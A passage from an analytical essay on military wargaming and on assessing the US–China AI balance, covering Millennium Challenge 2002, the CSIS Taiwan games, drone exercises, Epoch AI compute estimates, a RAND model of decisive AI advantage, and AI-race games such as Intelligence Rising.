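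Only some of the results reached commanders. General Tommy Franks, who would soon lead the invasion of Iraq, was already fitting his aircraft with a planning system from the exercise that had cost about $500,000. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), a favourable account by one of the command's analysts, reports that the command wanted some recommendations adopted immediately. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready. B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet Van Riper had sunk, later set up at least 20 red teams, groups that attack their own side's plans. The warning about cheap weapons had less effect. The National Security Archive (2024) endorsed the view that the game had foreshadowed the trouble American forces met in Iraq from 2003.

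### Taiwan, played 24 times

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built one wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, set in 2026, and played it 24 times under different assumptions. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes an August 2022 session in which retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials gathered around two maps of the region, one for the American side and one for the Chinese. A more detailed map in another room showed Chinese forces already positioned on Taiwan.

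CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) found that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in most scenarios. The defenders lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft and suffered tens of thousands of casualties. The US Navy typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Task & Purpose reported that three weeks of simulated fighting killed roughly half as many Americans as 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) summarised the outcomes of the 24 runs as ranging from a quick Chinese defeat through stalemate to a Chinese victory.

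The share of games the defenders won depends on how often CSIS chose to play each scenario, so it does not estimate their chances in a real war. In one scenario Taiwan fought alone and lost. If CSIS had played that scenario twelve times, China would have won at least half the games, even though the actual military balance would have been the same.

The comparisons between scenarios are more useful. The defence usually held, but it failed when the United States stayed out, so American intervention mattered more than most of the details the designers varied. Some of those details were about weapons whose performance was uncertain. For example, the designers did not know whether a long-range American missile built for targets on land could also hit ships, so they ran games under both assumptions. Losses were heavy under nearly all the assumptions in which America fought, so readers can be more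 confident in that finding than in any single casualty figure. The designers also published their assumptions in detail.

No invasion has taken place, so nobody can check the result against a real one. Any mistaken assumption that the designers did not think to vary also affects all 24 runs. A game designed in 2022 would probably have underrated small drones, which Ukraine and Russia have since used on a vast scale.

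### Drones after Ukraine

In March 2025 the US government held a wargame about defending bases at home from drones. Three months later Ukrainian agents, who had smuggled hundreds of small drones deep into Russia, used more than 100 of them to destroy between 20 and 40 warplanes on the ground. Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases* points out how quickly a theoretical danger had become real. An air force would have had little time to change how it parks its aircraft in response to such a game.

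Wargamers now bring in people who have fought with the new weapons. Ukrainian soldiers contributed their experience to Vistula Vanguard 26, a NATO game that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes in *Drones, electronic warfare, reconnaissance*. This partly substitutes for the Fleet Problems, but the experience comes from another country's war and goes out of date quickly. *Wargaming at the Edge of Reality* (2026), a report by the consultancy SPA from a wargaming conference in Poland, warns that battlefield innovation in Ukraine is moving faster than doctrine, and that studying a war first and applying the lessons later no longer works. SPA has a commercial interest in wargaming, but designers who wrote drone rules in 2022 would probably agree with the warning.

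Organisers still reverse early defeats in some exercises. During Combined Resolve, a field exercise in Germany in 2026, Ukrainian drone teams disabled an American armoured brigade so quickly that the organisers put its units back into play, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026). As in 2002, there was a practical reason to continue, because a brigade eliminated on the first morning would miss the rest of its training. The reset does no harm if someone records the first defeat as a finding of the exercise.

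Experts still disagree about how far drones will change war. In March 2026 the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall dismissed Ukraine's innovations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied that Iran's drones had recently challenged American and Gulf forces, which are better equipped than Ukraine's. Van Riper's fictional commander had used cheap weapons in the same waters in a 2002 wargame.

Disagreement about a new weapon affects a wargame through the numbers chosen for it. In a NATO-linked game reported by The Times, Russia seized a large part of Lithuania by attacking from three directions and using nuclear threats to hold off NATO. *War Games Show How 12,000 AI Drones Could Shatter Russia's Baltic Invasion* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the outcome changed dramatically if Lithuania had about 12,000 AI-enabled strike drones. The size of the change must depend on how often a drone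 hits. If one in ten destroys a vehicle, 12,000 drones destroy 1,200 vehicles. If jamming cuts that to one in forty, they destroy 300, and the invasion may well succeed.

### When nobody can test the weapon

These cases are famous partly because later events seemed to confirm or refute them, so they are a poor sample of wargames in general. They still suggest what separates useful games from misleading ones. Newport's games and the Taiwan games were repeated many times. The Navy checked Newport's rules against trials at sea and revised them. Newport's players were free to do what hurt the other side most, as Van Riper was at first. The Navy's planners had played the Newport games themselves.

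Designers can run a wargame repeatedly before the weapon is finished, but repetition doesn't correct a wrong number that every run shares, so they need to vary the uncertain numbers on purpose. Suppose Lithuania has 12,000 drones and must destroy 1,000 vehicles to stop the invasion. It succeeds if at least one drone in twelve destroys its target. A designer who doesn't know the real rate can still report that threshold, and engineers can then try to find out whether the drones would meet it.

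Checking the rules against trials is the hardest condition to meet. Extrapolation is no substitute for trials, though Newport and Joint Forces Command both extrapolated. Newport's rule writers credited aircraft with abilities they did not yet have, and were broadly right. In Joint Forces Command's 2002 game, Blue had an airborne laser for shooting down missiles, which the Pentagon later cancelled, and interceptors that would not enter service until a year after the game was set. Red, by contrast, had to justify each of its capabilities in detail. The Navy's advantage was that it had real aircraft to fly, so every exercise gave it a chance to notice that a rule was wrong.

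Designers of games about AI can use tests of current models by CAISI and others, but an umpire can't infer from a software test score what a government could do with the model in a crisis. A rule based on a model released in spring may also be out of date by autumn, and there is no AGI to test. The Naval War College faced a similar difficulty with cyber weapons, which were complex, new and poorly understood. According to CIMSEC, it brought in cyber experts to advise the umpires on the effects of players' moves, instead of relying on rules and simulation. This is sensible, but the result depends on which experts take part, so the organisers need to record the experts' reasoning.

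Organisers can let the opponent play freely without understanding the technology, but they must be willing to see their sponsor lose. The opponent may win by exploiting a fault in the simulation, as Van Riper perhaps did when the fleet appeared close to shore. Organisers can then correct the fault and let the opponent attack again to learn whether the fault or the sponsor's plan caused the loss. They cannot learn this if they script the opponent's defeat.

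Getting results to planners helps only if the results are sound. In Unified Vision 2001, a Joint Forces Command game held the year before Millennium Challenge, Van Riper played a landlocked power. The umpires told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The Blue commander never knew where the missiles were, but the umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated its concepts.

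## Compute and AI capability as a balance between rivals

Anyone who designs a wargame about an AI race has to decide how much compute each side has, how good its models are and how quickly both will change. A net assessor would try to measure these things first. Following Marshall's approach, they would compare the United States and China one area at a time, asking what analysts can measure, how well, and what each government would count as success. Public data from 2026 are good enough for a reasonable attempt at this for chips, but patchier for money and models, and poor for talent and military use.

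### Chips and data centres

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts and customs records. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip first shipped in 2022) with the same rated speed. By its estimate, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips enter the figures.

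According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), a ratio of about seven to one. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on the location of large chip clusters in May 2025, gave about three-quarters and 15%, or five to one. Neither ratio shows who uses the chips, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

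Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If the rest comes to 1.3 million, China's total could be between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Trade records suggest that Malaysia is one smuggling route. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made the estimate.

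The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's total would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

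The gap between a single Nvidia chip and a single Huawei chip depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 is rated almost seven times as fast as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT. If the Huawei chip costs $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much speed per dollar. At those prices, the two provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. But Nvidia's software is much more mature, so Epoch thinks the gap in actual use is wider than the gap in specifications.

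An assessor would also want to know how much of the gap comes from American export controls, which have changed direction during 2026. In January the US government began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026, but the chips are recorded as "Approved, not shipped". According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, without explaining why. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028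 or 2029.

BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued the November rule against renting chips abroad. Data centres abroad now need a licence to supply "significant" compute from advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parents in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers.

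Smuggling on this scale is good evidence that the controls restrict access to chips, since companies would be unlikely to pay smugglers for chips they could buy legally. But it doesn't show how much they restrict it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. The effect of the American bomber on Soviet air defence is hard to measure for the same reason.

Both governments can also read the same figures as progress. Washington wants China short of advanced chips and the rest of the world building on American technology, while Beijing wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Chan cites an estimate that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. A country can become more self-sufficient while falling further behind in total computing power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports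 that China set a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) of national computing capacity for 2025. That target covers computing in general, so an assessor can't compare it with Epoch's count of AI chips.

Large data centres are the easiest part of the contest to watch. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site now has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that is still incomplete, covering 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

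### Electricity, money and people

China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, Chan told Congress. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. Even if China's new plants produce only an assumed fifth of their rated output on average, one year's additions would supply about 108 gigawatts, more than twice as much. Generating capacity is well measured but does not show how much power reaches data centres. American companies have trouble getting the permits and grid connections to run the chips they can buy, whereas China could power far more chips than it can get. Huawei uses some of that power to compensate for weak chips by linking 384 of them into one system, which is less energy-efficient.

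The United States has a large lead over China in private AI investment and AI revenue. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reported almost nine times as much private AI investment in the United States as in China in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both figures probably understate China's effort. The first excludes state money, such as a new $138 billion national venture fund with robotics as a key target. The second does not reflect the models that many Chinese companies give away.

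Talent is the hardest of these to measure. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford University's latest AI Index, which found that the flow of AI experts moving to the United States has slowed to a trickle. SCSP, using older data, called the country a top destination. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. Migration figures leave out people who never move, and conference papers show little of what private laboratories do. SCSP observed that large American companies were publishing less of their research while the American count of AI papers and patents was starting to slip. A laboratory that becomes more secretive looks weaker by this measure, although it may be doing more research.

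### Models, algorithms and copying

The average Chinese lag of about seven months is surprisingly short given the difference in chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training compute were all that mattered, a seven-month lag would correspond to a 2.6-fold difference in training compute (5 to the power of 7/12), much less than the sevenfold difference in total compute.

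Part of the explanation is that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the laboratories that train the best models. Epoch AI reached this conclusion about the whole world, but it applies most strongly to the United States, where most of the chips are. Chinese laboratories have also worked hard on efficiency. Chan describes models that use only part of their network for each word, and others that store numbers in very compact formats to save memory.

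Algorithmic progress matters a great deal, but analysts measure it badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Epoch estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That range is too wide for an assessor to conclude much about who leads. Published methods help both sides, and outsiders can't evaluate unpublished ones.

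Copying accounts for some of the rest. In distillation, a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. The evidence comes from these companies, which have a commercial interest in the matter. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but thinks they can improve a model only so far, and points to genuine innovations in published Chinese research. The balance between copying and innovation affects any forecast of the gap, because a laboratory that relies on copying can stay close behind but has nobody to copy once it draws level.

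American companies and the officials who back them mostly define success as having the best model. A cheap model that is seven months behind may be good enough for a Chinese government that wants AI in factories and hospitals.

### Adoption by industry and armed forces

Evidence on adoption is mostly indirect. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have passed those of American ones, according to Chan, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Downloads show interest, but developers may never use the models they download, and most American models can't be downloaded. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats open models and China's industrial strength as parts of one strategy, which would make downloads abroad a goal in themselves.

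China leads in installing robots, while Chan regards Tesla and Google's Waymo as the world leaders in self-driving technology. An assessor of economic strength would want to know how much AI raises output per worker in each country, but neither country has a good figure for that.

Public information on military adoption is even worse. Chan says only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. SCSP's comparison measures models, investment, patents and talent, but not military use. An assessor with access to classified information might do better, but one relying on public sources would have to record this area as unknown.

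### How long until parity?

A simple calculation shows how much the estimated time to parity depends on what the assessor counts. The starting ratio and the rival's growth rates are invented for illustration. Suppose one side has ten times its rival's compute, and the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the rival's grows 3.5-fold. After one year the ratio is 10 × 2.5/3.5, or about 7.1, and it shrinks by the same proportion each year. It reaches one after ln(10) / ln(3.5/2.5) years, or about 6.8. If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, parity takes about 3.3 years.

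If the assessor counts only usable compute, and weaker software lets the rival get only 60% as much work as the leader from the same rated speed, the starting ratio becomes 16.7. If the assessor instead counts only chips that train frontier models, and the leader devotes 20% of its compute to that training while the rival devotes 40%, the ratio is 5.

| What the assessor counts | Starting ratio | Years to parity, rival growing 3.5-fold | Years to parity, rival growing 5-fold |
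|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, at rated speed | 10 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Usable compute only | 16.7 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Frontier training only | 5 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Both adjustments have some factual basis, but the percentages do not. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China when measured by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not match actual performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A government could choose to put a larger share of its chips into frontier training.

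The growth rates matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw compute, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. If a leader's capacity grew 4.6-fold a year and its rival's grew fivefold, the rival would need almost 28 years to close a tenfold gap.

China also seems likely to do much worse than the rival in the table. Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, and a rival that grows more slowly than the leader never reaches parity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from a Chinese share of about 11% of world AI compute, measured in electrical power, and assumes about 15% by 2031. On present evidence, China will not catch up in compute this decade unless the controls collapse or its chip industry improves much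 faster than Epoch expects. The gap in models could still close, as the seven-month lag shows.

### Does a lead become permanent?

Some analysts expect AI to produce a first-mover advantage, a lead that lasts because being first makes it hard for others to catch up. If they are right, a lead of even a few months could be decisive. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses a mathematical model to examine when this would happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

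He compares two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work a person can. The model tracks three gaps between them: *x* for the quality of their AI, *z* for how widely they use it, and *h* for hardware. All are logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.69 means twofold. If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap *y* is simply *x* + *z*. The leader starts with a temporary advantage lasting between 3 and 24 months. After that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, with some symbols simplified:

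- change in *x* = *a*·*x* + β·(the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = ρ·*x* + *b*·*z* − τ·(the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)
- change in *h* = μ·*y* + *c*·*h*

The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap closes as rivals imitate, hire and invest. With *a* at −0.14, a quality gap would halve in about five years. The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), and income buys hardware (μ). Use cannot grow far beyond what the hardware supports, and τ sets how strongly a shortage limits it.

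When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades if *a* + *b* is negative and *a*·*b* is greater than β·ρ. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. When both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, although each gap would close on its own. If the gaps in quality and use are equal, the logarithm of the lead then doubles about every seven years, so a twofold income lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen.

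This loop between use and quality is one of three routes to permanent dominance in the model. In another, hardware is scarce and the leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI, improve it and earn more. The fastest is an "intelligence explosion", in which *a* is positive because better AI speeds up AI development.

Nobody knows the real values of the coefficients, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in about half of the simulations, and the two converged in about a fifth.

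These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because they depend on the ranges. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive value, which assumes an intelligence explosion. This group produced 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The other 82 came from the roughly 1,500 runs in which quality gaps tend to close, or about one in eighteen of those runs. For a reader who doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement much, the risk of extreme dominance in this model is therefore nearer 5% than 50%. The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's gain in the speed of software progress would be unavailable to rivals.

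Sytsma then simulated what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. A medium-strength package that restricted the leader's chips and slowed its investment prevented the 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in 6.2% of those with one. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets did much less. Acting earlier helped in both cases. The simulations do not test the current American controls, because in them the follower restricts the leader, whereas today the country with more compute restricts its rival.

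The model also leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so a leader that reaches advanced AI in Sytsma's simulations can always rely on it to do as intended.

### The case for many races

The opposing view is that no single lead decides the contest. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND divided the competition into several races, and RAND's Joel Predd did similar work. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) combines their work into a "pentathlon": developing AGI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world market for AI, using it in the armed forces and intelligence, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. A country can lead in one area and trail in another, as the United States leads in compute but trails in robots.

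Jackson also borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use. Jackson expects accidents to be a normal part of the marathon, so what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the harm they cause. As an invented example, suppose that AI is worth 10 units a year to each of two countries. The first gets it two years earlier but loses 30% of the benefit to accidents, while the more careful second country loses 10%. The first therefore gains 7 a year and the second gains 9. Nine years after the first country starts, each has gained 63, and from the tenth year on the second is ahead. This result assumes that the first country doesn't use its two-year lead to pull further ahead, which Sytsma's model allows it to do.

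Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. In Sytsma's model, they would expect a low ρ, because better AI spreads only as fast as institutions can absorb it. The loop between use and quality would then be too weak to sustain a lead.

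Slow institutions do not rule out an intelligence explosion, however, because one could happen within a few laboratories without any change in hospitals or factories. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a lead in AI quality helps the leader extend it. China's lag has stayed between four and fourteen months since 2023, which looks more like steady catching up than a runaway lead. But people did most of the research for most of that period, so the record is weak evidence about what happens as AI does more of it.

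### Published scorecards

In its 2025 comparison of the two countries across twelve technologies, SCSP rated AI "Contested" with moderate confidence and gave the direction of change the same rating. SCSP's summary of key findings, however, lists AI among the fields where the United States still leads. The two statements are compatible if "contested" means a narrow lead under challenge, but each gives a different impression on its own. Much of the evidence was from 2023 and 2024, so the rating was already old when it appeared.

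In 2026 SCSP introduced a more systematic method. Analysts score each country from 1 to 5 on measures grouped under innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government support. They weight each measure as high, medium or low in importance and add a judgment about the trend. SCSP gives no overall score because that would require deciding how much each category matters.

The same difficulty arises within a category, where the weights are also a matter of judgment. Suppose the United States scores 5 on chips and 2 on electricity, and China scores 2 and 5. If chips get three times the weight of electricity, the United States leads by 4.25 to 2.75. If the weights are reversed, China leads by the same margin. SCSP acknowledges the subjectivity and tries to limit it by consulting several experts and using written scoring rules.

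SCSP's *State of Competition* so far lists 2026 scorecards for robotics, self-driving vehicles, quantum technology, biotechnology and small nuclear reactors, but none for AI itself. SCSP calls its quantum report a "strategic net assessment". Marshall might have objected to the name, because SCSP also intends its scorecards to lead to policy recommendations.

Jackson's pentathlon has no scores. It is more useful as a checklist, because it includes safety, which SCSP's five categories do not. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* instead ranks countries at each layer of the AI industry. It warns that both the trends and the measures keep shifting, and that every few months a change is large enough to upset the prevailing view.

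### Where the military analogy fails

Marshall compared forces that governments owned. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of it serves paying customers, some of them abroad. An assessor who counts it all as American power assumes that the US government could take it over in a crisis and that the companies, which compete with one another, would pool it. Even if the United States had seven times China's compute, its largest AI project might not have seven times the resources of China's largest.

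Governments also have reasons to show their weapons to a rival they want to deter, whereas AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Public tests therefore compare only the models that companies in each country have released. The true gap could be much wider than seven months if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones. A Chinese official would also have trouble judging the gap for the same reason.

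Parts of the AI balance also change too fast for a net assessment done at the traditional pace. In 1970 Marshall wanted twelve to eighteen months to compare American and Soviet forces properly. Quarterly sales of compute now grow 2.5-fold to fourfold in that time, and a Chinese laboratory can match the model that led when the study began. An assessor can still study power stations, chip factories and the habits of governments at the old pace, but needs to update model rankings every few months or leave them out.

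The deepest problem is that compute has no agreed use against an opponent. Marshall could chart how many tons of explosive a navy could deliver at each distance, but a tenfold advantage in chips might bring better weapons, faster economic growth, more effective hacking or more chatbot subscribers. An assessor could ask a narrower question, such as how many defended computer networks each side's models could break into in a month, but there is no good public figure for that.

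## Games about an AI race

Nobody knows how much military or economic power a lead in chips would bring, so someone has to make an assumption about it in any game about an AI race. In some games an umpire decides during play, and in others the designers script the course of AI progress in advance. These choices explain a good part of what the games have found.

### Four teams and a technology tree

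Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as unstructured role play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. It gained proper rules in 2019 and moved online in 2020. Government teams play the United States and China, company teams play firms such as Microsoft and Baidu, and each team may take only two policy actions a turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours each. Games usually had 8 to 12 players, though conference groups were much larger.

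Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Each turn, teams choose any policy actions they can think of and divide up their AI research. Research moves a team along a "technology tree" with two lanes, one for language and the ability to model the world, and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an AI that pursues its own goals, or a collection of very capable AI services. The designers call both "radically transformative AI".

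Teams can keep their research or policy actions secret. For example, the American team might publicly offer China a pause in AI development while secretly ordering its hackers to copy a Chinese company's best model. Meanwhile, the team playing that company might have secretly moved all its researchers into the second lane. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, works out the results of all the teams' choices together. The cyber power scores help him decide whether the theft succeeds, but he must judge on the spot whether the victim notices and how much the stolen model is worth.

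New AI applications also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can spend actions to reduce. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some cases everybody loses.

### What kept happening

Teams repeatedly stole AI models from one another. A trailing team could catch up this way without doing the research, so keeping a lead depended on computer security, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call cybersecurity's role critical. The rules encourage theft, since cyber power is one of only four resources on a team's scoresheet. But the pattern is plausible, since American laboratories already accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs.

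The companies also tended to side with their home governments, so a game with four sides became a contest between two national blocs. This is relevant to whether a net assessor should count the companies' compute as American power, but it can't settle the question, because the facilitators differed in how they handled a government's attempt to nationalise a company. A team that expects the umpire to let the government win has good reason to comply early.

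*The Pentagon and Silicon Valley Game Out the Tech Arms Race*, published in the space-industry newsletter Payload, describes a different game in which companies had more freedom to act. Players acting as heads of AI companies could raise money anywhere in the world, but taking it from some places, especially China, could lead the players in the US government to cut off their funding later. Debra Emmons, chief technology officer of the Aerospace Corporation, said that companies that raised a lot abroad before the government cracked down seemed to get ahead of those that stuck to safer investors. Some players also released their technology openly to undermine their rivals, much as Chinese laboratories do now. A government that treats the race as a contest between two national blocs would have trouble anticipating either move.

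Players of Intelligence Rising often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. This is partly because a team can sign a pause and continue its research in secret. Real governments could also hide work on algorithms, but large data centres would be much harder to hide. The game may therefore exaggerate how fragile an agreement on compute would be.

The losing side sometimes turned to military force. A government that expects its rival to reach AGI first and gain a permanent advantage might reasonably prefer war now to defeat later. A player with half an hour left in the game has another reason to attack, because she will not have to govern the country afterwards. Facilitators cannot separate these motives after the game.

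The study's most confident claim is that AI development outpaces government. In most games, the companies' progress raised new concerns faster than the government teams could plan for them. Policies came late, and even the forward-looking ones were often too modest. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The general pattern is therefore an assumption, and the finding is that players seldom prevented it. This finding is still useful because players could have regulated or invested in foresight from the first turn, and many of them knew the subject well.

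The emphasis on cooperation has a similar origin. A game that all players can lose together gives them a reason to cooperate that a strict contest would not. This shared loss may well be realistic, but a designer who thought AI posed no common danger would have left it out, and the players would probably have cooperated less.

### How much weight the 43 games can bear

The three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games. Saeri prepared notes for each facilitator from the record forms of their own games. Each facilitator then answered three questions about lessons, recurring storylines and changes in their own thinking, and the group sorted the answers into clusters on an online whiteboard. The results are therefore three people's recollections, aided by notes, of games played up to four years earlier.

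Only 17 of the 43 games had a completed form, which leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 12 of those forms mention a theft. The true rate could then be anywhere from 28% (12 of 43), if no theft took place in the other 26 games, to 88% (38 of 43), if all of them had one. The form also asked facilitators to rank eleven themes, including agreements, espionage and military threats. People who know they will have to rank espionage afterwards are more likely to notice it.

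The facilitators acknowledge these weaknesses. They also note that they regularly exchanged lessons, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. They differed on some things, including how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe, and that decision can determine who wins a game about AI risk.

The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This background made the players' ideas better informed, but most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, in circles already interested in AI risk. Nineteen games were for student groups, university courses or other training courses. Five were at conferences of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, and four were for AI companies. The study has no category for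 government officials. Eight games were held entirely online, and the places listed for the others are in Europe, the United States and Singapore. The people who played China were probably not Chinese officials, and were often students in Britain.

This matters less for the game's main purposes, which are to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of the dangers. The study serves them well as a catalogue of moves an AI strategist should consider, but it is poor evidence of how often real governments would make those moves.

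### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put all their players on the same side. RAND had already used the same method to study nuclear proliferation, and in 1995 ran it six times to examine attacks on information systems, as described in *Strategic Information Warfare*. The 1995 players came from the national security community and from the telecommunications and information industries. One aim was to help build a national consensus on strategy, which an exercise can do well without predicting anything.

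The two-hour AGI version has two turns, each opening with news. A player acting as national security adviser leads a discussion of courses of action that the players' fictional staffs have prepared. According to Girven, the first 52 runs produced more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. No one plays China, which appears only in the scenario, so no player can surprise the Americans with an unexpected Chinese move. The prepared options also limit play from the start, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising devise their own actions.

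The Two Moonshots scenario begins with China's $200 billion programme, and then an American company claims to have reached AGI. Predd and colleagues describe how the players interpreted this news in six runs.

The players spent much of the time considering whether to believe the Chinese timetable, which assumes that AGI is feasible within a year, and the American company's claim, which depends on the company's own definition of AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to have an established way of working with AI companies before a crisis.

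The players also discussed what was holding American companies back. They often favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified data that the government could share, including classified data. Then they argued about what the United States would lose if China won the race.

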